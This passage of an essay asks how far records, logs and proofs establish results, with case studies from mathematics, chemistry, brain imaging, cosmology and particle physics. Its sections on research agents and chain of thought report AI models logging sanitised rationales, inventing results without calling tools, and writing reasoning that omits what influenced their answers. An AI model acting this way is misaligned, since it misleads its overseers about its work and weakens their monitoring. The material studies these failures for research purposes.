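They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The company announced in September 2026 that solutions can "blow up", meaning they stop being smooth after a finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean result needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it proves less than the paper claims. The two also derive their bounds differently.

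Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't show the paper to be right, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI has said that its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the code can establish the theorem without showing that the paper's lemmas, which other mathematicians might want to use, are correct. They can take a lemma from the Lean code instead, if they can find and read it.

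Writing the paper from the code avoids some of this trouble. Sothanaphan (2026) did this in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, working from a Lean proof that Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced together. The prose can still contain mistakes, but readers can compare it with a proof that Lean has already checked.

### Proofs that a computer ran a program

A computation can also carry evidence of its own correctness. Suppose a company pays someone else to multiply two large n × n matrices, A and B, and receives a matrix C in return. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes about n³ steps. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a cheaper check. Choose a column r of random zeros and ones, and compare

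A(Br) with Cr

This takes a number of steps proportional to n². The two columns always match if C is correct and differ at least half the time if it is wrong, so a wrong answer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty independent checks.

Cryptographers have extended this idea to general programs. The computer that runs the program turns the run into a large system of equations, which has a solution only if every step followed the rules. It then produces a short proof, which anyone can check quickly, that the equations have a solution. Many of these schemes depend on certain mathematical problems being too hard for a cheat to solve. Producing the proof usually takes far more work than running the program, but some schemes let people check the result without seeing the data, which they would need to rerun the program.

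The proof establishes that program P, given input x, produced output y. The tablet laboratory could use such a proof to show a customer that its script turned the stored peak areas and a weight of 50 mg into a result of 50 mg, without disclosing the peak areas. If the balance signed its readings electronically, the customer could also know that the weight came from that balance. But the powder would still be damp, so the result would be wrong by 5 mg.

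The laboratory could also try to prove that the script implements the correct formula. The proof would fail because the script leaves out the purity p, so attempting such a proof can expose a fault that a rerun would repeat. Someone would still have to include p in the specification and then measure it.

### Verified programs and physical machines

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer distinguishes a program as an abstract object from the same program running on a physical machine. Mathematicians can define an abstract machine by its rules and then prove what any program will do on it. A physical computer is a causal system, and people can only judge whether it follows the rules from empirical evidence, which might be misleading. Fetzer therefore argues that a proof can establish what a program will do if the machine behaves as the axioms describe,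 but cannot guarantee that the machine will behave that way.

Many computer scientists were angry about the article, and some complained that nobody in the field had claimed otherwise. The logician Jon Barwise gave a more useful reply in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He agreed that a proof concerns a mathematical model of the computer, but pointed out that all applied mathematics concerns models. Engineers calculate the load on a mathematical model of a bridge, and the calculation is useful even though the real bridge might contain bad steel.

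Later evidence supports both of them. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) tested several compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One compiler, CompCert, had a machine-checked proof covering most of its work. They found no wrong translations in the part the proof covered, but they did find some in the parts it left out. The proof had removed a kind of error common in other compilers, but the unproved parts still needed testing.

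### Models of natural systems

A computer can also run a program flawlessly when the program describes nature badly. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue that scientists can verify part of a model's mathematics by comparing the computer's solution with an exact one, but cannot verify that the whole model is true, because natural systems are open. A groundwater model, for instance, needs values for how easily water moves through rock that nobody has sampled, so modelers have to estimate them.

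A good match with observations does not prove that a model is true either. If a model predicts that the water level will fall by a metre and it does, it is a fallacy to conclude that the model is true, because a different model could predict the same fall. Two errors can also cancel out, as they could in the tablet test. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can confirm a model to some degree but never verify it, and that models are most useful for guiding further study and challenging existing ideas.

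Edward Rykiel (1996), in *Testing Ecological Models*, replies that this sets the wrong standard. For him, validating a model means showing that it is accurate enough for a stated purpose under stated conditions, not that it is true. Weather forecasters can meet his standard because they compare their predictions with new observations every day, and their archive of forecasts and outcomes shows how often they are wrong. Someone who models groundwater around a nuclear waste store for the next 10,000 years can keep equally careful records, but will never have such an archive for the period that matters.

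## Whether a record can be complete and faithful

Arguing from a record to the truth of a result assumes that the record is complete and faithful, so anyone who relies on that argument needs some reason to believe the record is both. The proof assistant Lean rejects a proof with a missing step, but nothing does the same for a laboratory's log, and a log with a gap can look exactly like one without. Even honest people can keep records that are neither complete nor faithful.

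### Building a laser from written instructions

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got one to work at much above half that. Other laboratories soon tried to build their own version of the device, which became known as the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser. For *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how they learned to do it. He interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were building it in the summer of 1971, and later at the North American laboratories that had passed on the technique. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the sources included internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or someone had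 moved between the two.

Some gaps in the written sources were deliberate, because the laboratories were competing. Scientists would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing more. One told Collins, "I've always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth."

Other gaps arose because nobody knew what mattered. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory realised that another group's laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. He noticed this only because of his earlier experience. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy did not work, and the group gave up, unable to explain why. Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory sent out equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had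 to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not make them, and Collins estimates that it could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Collins (2001) calls this kind of knowledge tacit, meaning knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot set out, or have not set out, in formulas, diagrams or instructions. Some of it could be written down. Anyone could record the inductance, for example, once they knew it mattered. In 1974, though, Collins made the stronger claim that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible to write down. His example is a pupil solving an equation, who has to know an endless list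 of rules, such as that *x* means the same thing in chalk as in print, and the same on any day of the week, but may mean something else in the next equation.

The laser study supports the weaker claim much better than the stronger one. Collins acknowledged that a laboratory might one day build the laser from published sources. He mentioned an unusually detailed later article that included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to follow it when he wrote, and had begun by telephoning its authors to ask whether the tolerances were right.

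The transformer is the most worrying case for someone checking an audit trail. A complete record includes everything that affected the result, so nobody can confirm that a record is complete without knowing what affects the result. An analyst in the tablet laboratory who doesn't suspect that water affects the result has no reason to note how long the bottle of powder stood open. Anyone checking the record can confirm only that it includes everything people currently think is relevant.

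### The experimenter's regress

These gaps led to few false beliefs about TEA lasers, because it was obvious when one was working. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber made a claim that was much harder to check. He reported that large aluminium bars in his laboratory had picked up gravitational waves far stronger than theory predicted. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing, which meant either that Weber's signals were spurious or that the other detectors were not good enough.

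Collins used this dispute to describe the experimenter's regress. Physicists needed a good detector to find out whether strong gravitational waves were reaching the Earth. But to find out whether a detector was good, they had to see whether it gave the right result, and the right result depended on whether the waves were there. Fuller records would not have broken this circle, because both sides could have published every setting of their equipment and still disagreed about whose equipment worked.

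Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that physicists had other ways to test a detector. They fed artificial pulses of known energy into the bars, and the critics' method of analysis detected these better than Weber's did. Weber had also reported simultaneous signals in his detector and another laboratory's, but the two laboratories used different time standards, so he had matched data taken four hours apart. According to an account in Nautilus, the critics' results were "far more credible" than Weber's, and by 1975 physicists had agreed that his claim was unsubstantiated.

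Collins answered that the artificial pulses were a fair test only if gravitational waves would affect the bars similarly. Weber could have rejected that assumption and held out longer. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) looks for common ground and describes the dispute as both social and evidential. On this view, the experiments alone may not have forced an end to the dispute, but physicists had good reasons to trust one side more than the other.

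Franklin's argument about Weber is more convincing than Collins's. Physicists could test the detectors with artificial pulses without first settling whether the disputed waves existed. Collins is right that this test needed an assumption about the pulses, and some fields have no substitute for the real signal that everyone accepts. But the tablet laboratory can test its procedure on a sample whose drug content another laboratory has already measured. Records could not show whose detector worked, but the times on Weber's data did reveal a mistake.

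### What an agent's software leaves out

A research agent's record can be incomplete, even though agents seem to avoid the problem of tacit knowledge because they act by issuing commands that software can store. The software that runs an agent, often called its harness, records only what passes through it. In their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out that the record will miss a file edited by hand or a tool the agent calls by some other route. They also warn that an agent may log a "sanitized rationale" while something else determines what it does. Developers have good tools for recording runs, but none forces an agent to produce a complete and faithful record.

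Suppose a colleague opens the tablet data between two of the agent's runs and deletes a peak that looks odd. The log then contains two runs of the same script on a file with the same name, with different results. A reader will find the reason only if the harness also stored the file's contents at each run.

Developers often don't publish the logs they have. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with execution traces or random seeds, the starting numbers that fix a program's random choices. Without these, a reader usually cannot repeat a particular run. For 67% of the systems, the developers disclosed how they chose which results to report. For the rest, a reader cannot tell how many runs they discarded. One person classified all the systems. A second person classified ten of them from their abstracts, and the two agreed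 90% of the time about what the developers had released but only 60% of the time about selection, so the 67% figure is rough. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code runs.

The missing traces matter because an agent can report a number that no run produced. A reader can't detect this from a plausible program, but can from a stored run with its seed and output file. Ding and colleagues describe a related failure in which a model makes up a result instead of calling the tool that would have produced it. The result looks normal in the model's text, but if the harness logs tool calls separately, a reader can see that the model never made the call. Agents' logs may also contain choices that their final reports omit.

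Human approval raises the same difficulty. If the log records only that a scientist approved a step, a reader cannot tell whether the scientist studied the agent's work for an hour or approved it without checking.

### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not be an accurate record of why the model answered as it did. Researchers test whether it is by changing something that should affect the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

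In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it. In those cases, the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) groups this study with one from 2023 that found the same pattern.

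With a rate like this, silence about a hint reveals very little. Suppose a hint determines half of a model's answers, the model mentions it in 25% of those cases, and it never mentions a hint that it did not use. If the reasoning contains no mention, the probability that the hint determined the answer is

(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 0.43

The reader started at 50% and, after reading the whole chain of thought, is at 43%.

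These figures come from early 2025 models, and later models may do better or worse. Planted hints are also unusual, but *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that found frequent unfaithful reasoning in more natural settings too. It notes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

The strongest reply is that a hint gives away the answer, so the model doesn't need to reason about it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. If an agent has to work through a long calculation in writing, the written steps are probably part of how it reaches the answer. A sentence about why it chose one method over another deserves less trust, because the agent could have made the same choice without writing it. Researchers have also warned that models' written reasoning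 may become harder to monitor.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions for faithful reasoning that also work well for testing a record. Suppose the tablet agent's instructions mention that earlier batches all contained 50 mg.

- Its reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer.
- It is complete if it captures everything in the instructions that affected the answer. If the agent relied on the earlier batches without mentioning them, the reasoning is incomplete.
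- It is necessary if changing the reasoning would change the answer. If the agent would have reported 50 mg whatever it had written, the reasoning is a rationalisation.

A reader cannot tell from the log alone whether something was necessary for the answer. Someone has to alter the reasoning, or remove the sentence about earlier batches, and run the agent again to see whether the answer changes. So a log is much more useful if it identifies the exact version of the model and people can still run that version.

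A model's stated reasons can still help a reader find a fault, as an analyst's notes can. If the agent wrote that it treated the powder as pure, a reader knows to check how the script handles purity. The reader has to check this even if the agent wrote nothing about it.

### How a hash chain protects a log

Someone can also change a record after it is written. A common protection is a hash chain, which uses a hash function to turn any piece of data into a short string of characters called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

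For the tablet log, the software calculates the hash of the first entry. It then joins that hash to the second entry and calculates the hash of the two together, and it continues in this way down the log. If H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of text, then

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

With invented hashes, much shorter than real ones, the log might look like this:

```
entry                               hash
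1  09:02  powder weight 50.0 mg     7c1e
2  09:40  peak areas stored         b904
3  10:15  script result 50 mg       2fd8
```

Suppose someone later changes the weight in entry 1 to 45.0 mg. The hash of that entry will no longer be 7c1e. Because each hash is used to calculate the next, the second and third hashes will no longer match either. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

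A person who controls the whole log can get round this by recalculating every hash after making the change. To prevent that, the laboratory has to regularly give the latest hash to someone else, such as a customer. Once the customer has 2fd8, they can tell if the laboratory alters or deletes any of these three entries. The laboratory can still rewrite entries undetected if it made them after it last sent a hash. The chain does not restore the original entries, so someone needs to keep a copy.

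A hash chain protects an entry only once the software has written it. An analyst who never weighed the powder could type in 50.0 mg, and the chain would preserve the invented weight as securely as a real one. The laboratory could also run the test five times, keep a separate chain for each run, and send the customer only the chain with the best result. This would be harder if the customer received a hash at the start of each run, before anyone knew the result.

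Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to code, works similarly. Each saved version contains the hash of the version before it.

### The Transparent Psi Project

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments that seemed to show that people could sense future events. In the first, people guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid an erotic picture, and a computer chose the correct curtain only after they had guessed. They were right in 53.07% of 1,560 trials. Guessing alone would produce a score that high in fewer than one experiment in a hundred. Few psychologists believed the result, but many worried that their usual methods had produced it.

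Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, repeated this experiment and kept an unusually thorough record. Even when researchers publish their plans in advance and their data afterwards, readers cannot see what happened in between. Kekecs and colleagues call this the "transparency gap" and wanted to close it.

A panel of 29 experts, including Bem, agreed on the design. Fifteen of them favoured extrasensory perception as the explanation of Bem's results and 14 did not. The panel also approved a written conclusion for every possible outcome before the study began, so the authors could not decide afterwards how much to claim. Each participant made 36 guesses, but only the 18 with erotic pictures counted towards the main result. The authors planned four statistical tests and would claim support for either side only if all four agreed.

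The experiment ran on a central server, which sent the results to GitHub, a public website for Git projects, in batches of 200 rows (about five participants). Anyone could download the results during the study, and a public web page updated the analysis as data arrived. Experimenters filmed a practice session to show that they could follow the instructions, and they logged every real session. Two research auditors and a computing auditor examined the project and published reports.

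Ten laboratories in nine countries tested 2,115 people. In 37,836 trials the participants guessed correctly 49.89% of the time, and all four tests supported the hypothesis that they did no better than chance. The estimated success rate lay between 49.11% and 50.67%, well below Bem's figure.

Kekecs and colleagues conclude that Bem's original finding is probably an artefact, but they do not claim to have ruled out extrasensory perception. Their simulations suggest that a study of this design would wrongly support chance more than half the time if people's true success rate were 50.2%. They say their methods dealt with the sources of bias they could identify, but that some unrecognised condition might still matter. The laser builders faced the same limit with the transformer.

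They also say that sending data straight to an outside site shows whether anyone changed the data after arrival, but that the session logs are weaker evidence because experimenters wrote them and could have introduced bias. The safeguards also took a lot of time. Agreeing on the design took about nine months, which they think is too long for most studies.

The record itself had faults. The server overwrote its log of who had accessed it every few days, and nobody noticed until the end of data collection. The original article reported this. After it appeared, James Kennedy, who had experience of audits in regulated clinical trials, did his own audit and found more faults. In August 2023 Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues published a correction. The team had planned to copy every change in the experiment's software to GitLab, another outside site, while the study ran. A new developer misunderstood,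 and GitLab received only the starting version. The full history stayed on the project's own server, so no outsider held the later hashes. The original article had nevertheless stated that the software updated itself from the outside copy every five minutes.

The correction also withdrew the claim that the computing auditor was independent, because he had published with the head of one of the participating laboratories. The team had spent months looking for someone independent and could not afford any of the quotes. Experimenters had also restarted at least five sessions after crashes or lost connections, against their instructions, so some people may have been counted twice.

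Kennedy thought these deviations were unlikely to have affected the conclusions. The computing auditor had examined the software afterwards and considered undetected tampering very unlikely. But Kekecs and colleagues acknowledge that some of the deviations could have cast doubt on the result if the study had found evidence for precognition.

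## Documented procedures that gave wrong answers

The faults in the Transparent Psi Project's record probably did not affect its conclusion, but a well-documented procedure can still give a wrong answer. This has happened because of a program in chemistry, a statistical method in brain imaging, the interpretation of a signal in cosmology, and a cable in particle physics. Anyone who read the chemists' program closely enough could have found the error, but nobody could have found the faulty cable by reading.

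### Chemical shifts that depended on the computer

Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy puts a substance in a strong magnetic field and measures the frequencies at which its atomic nuclei absorb radio waves. Each nucleus has a chemical shift, its frequency relative to a reference compound, which depends on the atoms around it. To identify an unknown molecule, chemists can calculate the shifts for several candidate structures and see which set best matches the measurements. In 2014 Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published a protocol for doing this in *Nature Protocols*. Anyone could read the instructions and the accompanying Python scripts, which process the output files from the calculations.

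Most molecules can bend into several shapes, each with its own shifts. The scripts take an average, in which shapes with lower energy count for more because the molecule spends more time in them:

calculated shift = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …

Here δ is the shift for one shape and w is the fraction of time the molecule spends in it. The energies, which determine w, come from one set of files and the shifts from another, so the program has to match them up. In simplified form, the scripts did it like this:

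```
energy_files = glob.glob("*energy.out")
shift_files  = glob.glob("*shift.out")
pairs = zip(energy_files, shift_files)
```

The first two lines collect the names of the files, and the third pairs each energy file with the shift file in the same position. This works if both lists are in alphabetical order, but Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts* explains that Python's `glob` module leaves the order to the operating system. In an invented example, a molecule spends 90% of its time in a shape with a shift of 170 and 10% in one with a shift of 173, so the average is 170.3. If one list comes back in the wrong order, the script swaps the weights and reports 172.7 without an error message.

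In 2019 a group at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa was studying compounds from a cyanobacterium, hoping to find some that work against cancer. Yuheng Luo ran the scripts and got values that did not match the group's earlier ones, according to a news report circulated by EFCOG (2019), an association of US energy contractors. When other students ran the code on their own computers, they realised that the answer depended on the operating system. *Characterization of Leptazolines A-D* (Neupane, Neupane and colleagues, 2019) reported both this finding and the compounds. According to ChemistryViews, the group tested Windows 10, Ubuntu 16 (a version of Linux) and two versions of macOS, and got wrong results on Ubuntu and one of the macOS versions. They then changed the scripts to sort the files and to warn the user about possible problems. Willoughby, who wrote the code, thanked them and said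 that the operating system had handled the sorting properly when he wrote it.

Nobody knows how many published structures the fault affected. Philip Williams, who led the Hawaiian group, estimated that it may have affected 150 to 160 studies, according to Computing. That is close to the number of times other scientists had cited the code, and Chemistry World notes that not every citing study is likely to have used it. The wrong values were only slightly off, so many chemists would have picked the same structure anyway. Readers can't narrow the figure from the published papers, because chemists seldom state which operating system they used.

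This error was visible in the record from the start. Python's documentation warns that `glob` returns files in arbitrary order, so a programmer who knew this could have found the fault in 2014 without running anything. In practice, it was found only after two runs gave different results. A rerun on the original computer would have given the same result as the first run. So would a rerun on any other computer if the authors had packaged their operating system with the code, as many computational scientists now do to make their results reproducible. Readers could at least have used such a package to identify which results to recheck.

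### False activity in brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which accompany activity in the brain. Researchers typically scan a group of people while they do a task and report the regions that respond to it. The software divides the brain into many thousands of small blocks, called voxels, and tests each one. With so many tests, some voxels will pass by chance, so researchers need a correction that keeps false findings rare across the whole brain. A popular method looks for clusters:

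1. Choose a threshold, such as a P-value below 0.01, and keep the voxels that pass it.
2. Join neighbouring voxels into clusters.
3. Calculate how large a cluster chance alone is likely to produce, and report only clusters larger than that.

If the calculation in the third step is right, a study of a task with no effect on the brain will report a cluster only 5% of the time. But the calculation relies on a model of how strongly each voxel resembles its neighbours. If voxels in real scans resemble each other over longer distances than the model assumes, chance will produce larger clusters than the calculation allows for, and the software will report too many of them.

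In 2016, Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested the standard analyses in three common software packages for brain imaging. They took public scans of 499 healthy people resting in the scanner, pretended that these people had performed a task at certain times, and ran about three million analyses on randomly drawn groups. Nobody had done the task, so every cluster of brain activity that an analysis linked to it was a false positive. False positives should have appeared in 5% of the analyses, but in the worst conditions they appeared in as many as 70%.

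A laboratory could document such an analysis perfectly, and a rerun would find the same clusters. But the premise that steps of this kind usually give true results was wrong. Eklund and his colleagues could test it because they had many runs for which they knew the right answer.

Some specialists were not surprised by the failure. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* summarises the tests more favourably, saying that methods that judge a region by its highest peak behaved well and that those that judge it by its size failed only when researchers used a low threshold in the first step. The paper calls this failure "well known", because the formula for cluster size is an approximation that does not hold at low thresholds. If so, a reader who knew the theory could have suspected a problem from the threshold, which a study's methods section usually gives. But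 someone had to run the analyses on data with no effect to learn that the poor approximation could turn an intended 5% error rate into 70%.

The error rate also depends on details few readers would question. In *Cluster failure*, a commentary with the same main title as the 2016 article, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) point out that software resamples each person's scan onto a common grid before comparing people. The results depend heavily on how fine that grid is. Eklund and his colleagues had used the default of 2 mm and had not discussed the choice. This is a fair objection to treating any single error rate as a property of the method, but it does little to defend the published studies, since many of them presumably used the default too.

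One of the faults was an ordinary programming error. While testing the packages, Eklund and his colleagues found that a program in one of them, AFNI, had searched too small an image for 15 years, which made clusters look more significant than they were. As with the file-sorting fault, anyone could have found the error in the code.

The 2016 article originally claimed that its results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the whole literature, but many of those studies had not used the method at all. Nichols later estimated that about 3,500 had combined cluster inference with the low threshold that caused the most trouble, and the journal published a correction that replaced the 40,000 figure with "a number of". *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018), a reply to critics, put the share of fMRI studies that used the most problematic version at 10% or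 more, which is broadly consistent with Nichols's estimate.

Even the lower figure counts studies that used a weak method, and many of their findings may be true. A 70% false-positive rate applies only when there is no effect. If a task has a strong effect on the brain, a study with a bad threshold will usually still detect it. Using no formal correction for multiple tests is worse, and *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites an earlier survey in which 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported none. A reader can learn what correction a study reported from its article, but can't tell which findings are false without reanalysing the scans. Eklund and his colleagues complained in 2016 that most researchers had not archived their scans.

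### A signal from dust

In March 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced signs of gravitational waves from the beginning of the universe. According to the theory of inflation, the universe expanded enormously in its first instant. That expansion would have produced gravitational waves, which would have left a faint swirling pattern, called B-modes, in the polarisation of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. Cosmologists describe the strength of the waves with a number r, which is zero if there were none. The team's paper, *BICEP2 I (2014)*, put r at about 0.2.

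The telescope had a 26 cm aperture and 500 detectors tuned to 150 GHz. A companion article, *BICEP2 II (2014)*, documents the instrument and three years of observations, which produced the deepest polarisation maps yet made on that scale. The team also tested for equipment faults by splitting the data in many ways and checking that the halves agreed.

The B-modes that BICEP2 detected were real. The Keck Array, a set of five similar receivers at the same site, observed the same patch of sky at the same frequency. Ade, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *BICEP2 / Keck Array V*, found the excess again and judged the new data consistent with the old. The measurement had therefore been replicated with new receivers, and its record had no faults. But dust in our own galaxy also emits polarised microwaves that contain B-modes.

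A telescope that observes at one frequency has no direct way to tell the two apart. Leaving aside noise and some smaller effects, let g be the contribution of gravitational waves at 150 GHz and d the contribution of dust. In the units that cosmologists use, the microwave background is equally bright at every frequency, while dust is roughly 25 times brighter at 353 GHz than at 150 GHz:

signal at 150 GHz = g + d
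signal at 353 GHz ≈ g + 25d

BICEP2 had measured only the first line, and one equation cannot determine two unknowns. The team knew this, so it estimated d from several models of the dust and concluded that dust was too faint to explain the signal. It also compared its maps with older ones at 100 GHz, but the older maps were too noisy to reveal much about dust. In the first version of the article, one of the models relied on information from conference talks about Planck, a European satellite that was mapping the whole sky. The team later dropped that model because nobody could say how uncertain it was.

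A reader could therefore see from the article that the conclusion depended on an estimate of dust that nobody had measured well in that part of the sky. Other cosmologists noticed this within weeks. *A joint analysis of Planck and BICEP2 B modes (2014)*, first posted that May, used the published results but assumed almost nothing about the amount of dust. Without a strong assumption about dust, the data favoured explanations without gravitational waves.

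The two teams combined their maps to find out how much dust there was. Planck had observed polarisation at seven frequencies from 30 to 353 GHz, but in this patch of sky its maps near 150 GHz were about 20 times noisier than those from the South Pole. The teams looked for patterns that appeared in both the South Pole maps and Planck's 353 GHz maps, because random noise in one map does not match noise in the other. In *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data*, Ade, Aghanim and colleagues (2015) reported strong evidence for dust and no statistically significant evidence for gravitational waves. They concluded, with 95% confidence, that r is below 0.12.

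This result doesn't rule out such waves, since a weaker signal could still be hidden under the dust. It also relied on an assumption, taken from Planck's observations of other parts of the sky, about how the brightness of dust changes with frequency. But it removed the support for the original claim and left the measurements intact, so a record of only "B-modes at 150 GHz, of uncertain origin" would have needed no correction. The joint analysis also used BICEP2's maps to detect, very clearly, the B-modes that appear when the gravity of matter bends the old light on its way to us.

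### Neutrinos that seemed to beat light

OPERA was an underground detector at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. It recorded neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, from a beam that the physics laboratory CERN sent from about 730 km away near Geneva. In September 2011, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. If this was right, the neutrinos had travelled faster than light, which the theory of relativity does not allow.

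The article contains an unusually full account of the measurement. Light covers about 18 metres in 60.7 nanoseconds, and the surveyors knew the distance to within 20 centimetres. The Swiss national metrology institute calibrated the equipment that linked the clocks at the two ends, and its German counterpart checked the link independently. The analysis used 16,111 neutrino events. The physicists also worked blind, using outdated settings from 2006 until they had finished calibrating everything, so that they could not steer towards an answer they liked. The blind result was an early arrival of 1,048.5 nanoseconds. They then applied all the corrections at once:

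1,048.5 − 987.8 = 60.7 nanoseconds

They estimated a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic one, from the equipment and the calibrations, of 7.4. Combining the two in the usual way gives

√(6.9² + 7.4²) ≈ 10.1 nanoseconds

so the effect was six times its uncertainty. Chance would almost never produce a result like that. The physicists did not claim to have overturned relativity. They wrote that they could not explain the effect by any error they knew of, declined to interpret it, and said that they would keep looking for unknown ones.

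A GPS receiver on the surface sent time signals to OPERA's master clock through 8.3 km of optical fibre, and the calculation allowed 40,996 nanoseconds for the trip, give or take one. But a connector was not fully plugged in, so less light reached the receiver at the far end, which responded more slowly and added about 73 nanoseconds to the delay. The master clock therefore ran late and recorded every neutrino as arriving too early. A second fault, in the oscillator that kept the clock running between signals, made the recorded times later and hid part of the error.

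The physicists did not find this with their first new test. In October and November 2011, CERN sent very short pulses, each about 3 nanoseconds long, so that OPERA could match each neutrino to the pulse it came from. This ruled out a mistake in the statistical analysis, which many outsiders had suspected first. But the signals still went through the same fibre, and the 20 neutrinos timed in this test also appeared to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early.

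The 2011 article gives the fibre's delay, its uncertainty and the two methods that had agreed on it, but not when the delay was measured. For a similar delay at CERN, it reports that the team had repeated the measurement three times in the previous two years. According to *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues, 2012), the team measured the fibre in 2006 and 2007, and not again until December 2011. The neutrino data, from 2009 to 2011, therefore depended on a delay that nobody had checked for at least a year before data collection began. A reader who had asked for these dates would have had a good reason to want the fibre measured again, but could not have concluded from them that the delay had changed.

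Agafonova and colleagues also worked out when the fault began, using data from LVD, a detector about 160 metres from OPERA. They had first compared the two experiments' data to study showers of cosmic rays. The mountain above the laboratory has a thin spot on one side, which lets through muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, that travel almost horizontally and cross both detectors. Using 306 such muons recorded from mid-2007 to March 2012, they found that OPERA's clock was off by 73 nanoseconds, give or take 9, between August 2008 and December 2011, compared with the periods before and after. LVD's clock was stable throughout.

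This comparison used records the two experiments had been storing for years, so much of the evidence for the fault already existed when the physicists announced their result, though half of it was in the other experiment's files. The comparison did not use the neutrino beam or the distance to CERN, so it could not share most of the errors people had worried about.

With the delays corrected, a revised version of the OPERA article gives an early arrival of 6.5 nanoseconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 and a systematic uncertainty of about 8, so there is no sign that neutrinos travel faster than light. The short pulses now arrive 1.9 nanoseconds late, plus or minus 3.7. The revision also raises the uncertainty for the fibre from 1 nanosecond to 3.7. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reports a result from the same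 beam, timed with a different detector at Gran Sasso, that agrees with the corrected one. OPERA repeated its measurement with another dedicated beam in 2012 and again found no difference from the speed of light.

### Errors a reader can find and errors that need outside evidence

An error is visible in the record if a sufficiently knowledgeable reader could establish it without new measurements. The file-sorting fault and the programming error in AFNI were both visible. The loose connector was not, because the record contained the fibre's previous delay but not its current one.

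In a common and useful case between these, a reader can see that a check is missing but not whether the result is wrong. BICEP2's article showed that the team had only a rough idea of how much dust there was. A low cluster threshold in a brain-imaging study's methods section showed that the study depended on a doubtful approximation. OPERA's article would have revealed a missing check if it had given the dates of the fibre measurements. In each case the right response was to lower one's confidence and ask for a particular piece of evidence. A record can save years by showing people which evidence they need, but they still have to obtain it.

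New data help only if they don't share the suspected fault, as with the tablet laboratory's damp powder. More observations at 150 GHz could not separate dust from gravitational waves, however many receivers were used, and timing more neutrinos through the same fibre could not show that the fibre was slow. The tests that worked used a second frequency, a second detector and, for the brain scans, data in which the right answer was known to be no effect. A detailed record helps people choose such a test because it lists what the first measurement depended on.

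How much a reader can find also depends on what people know at the time. Once the Hawaiian chemists published their finding, anyone could search other scripts for the same mistake. Some errors that now take an experiment to find will become easy to spot once somebody has done that experiment.

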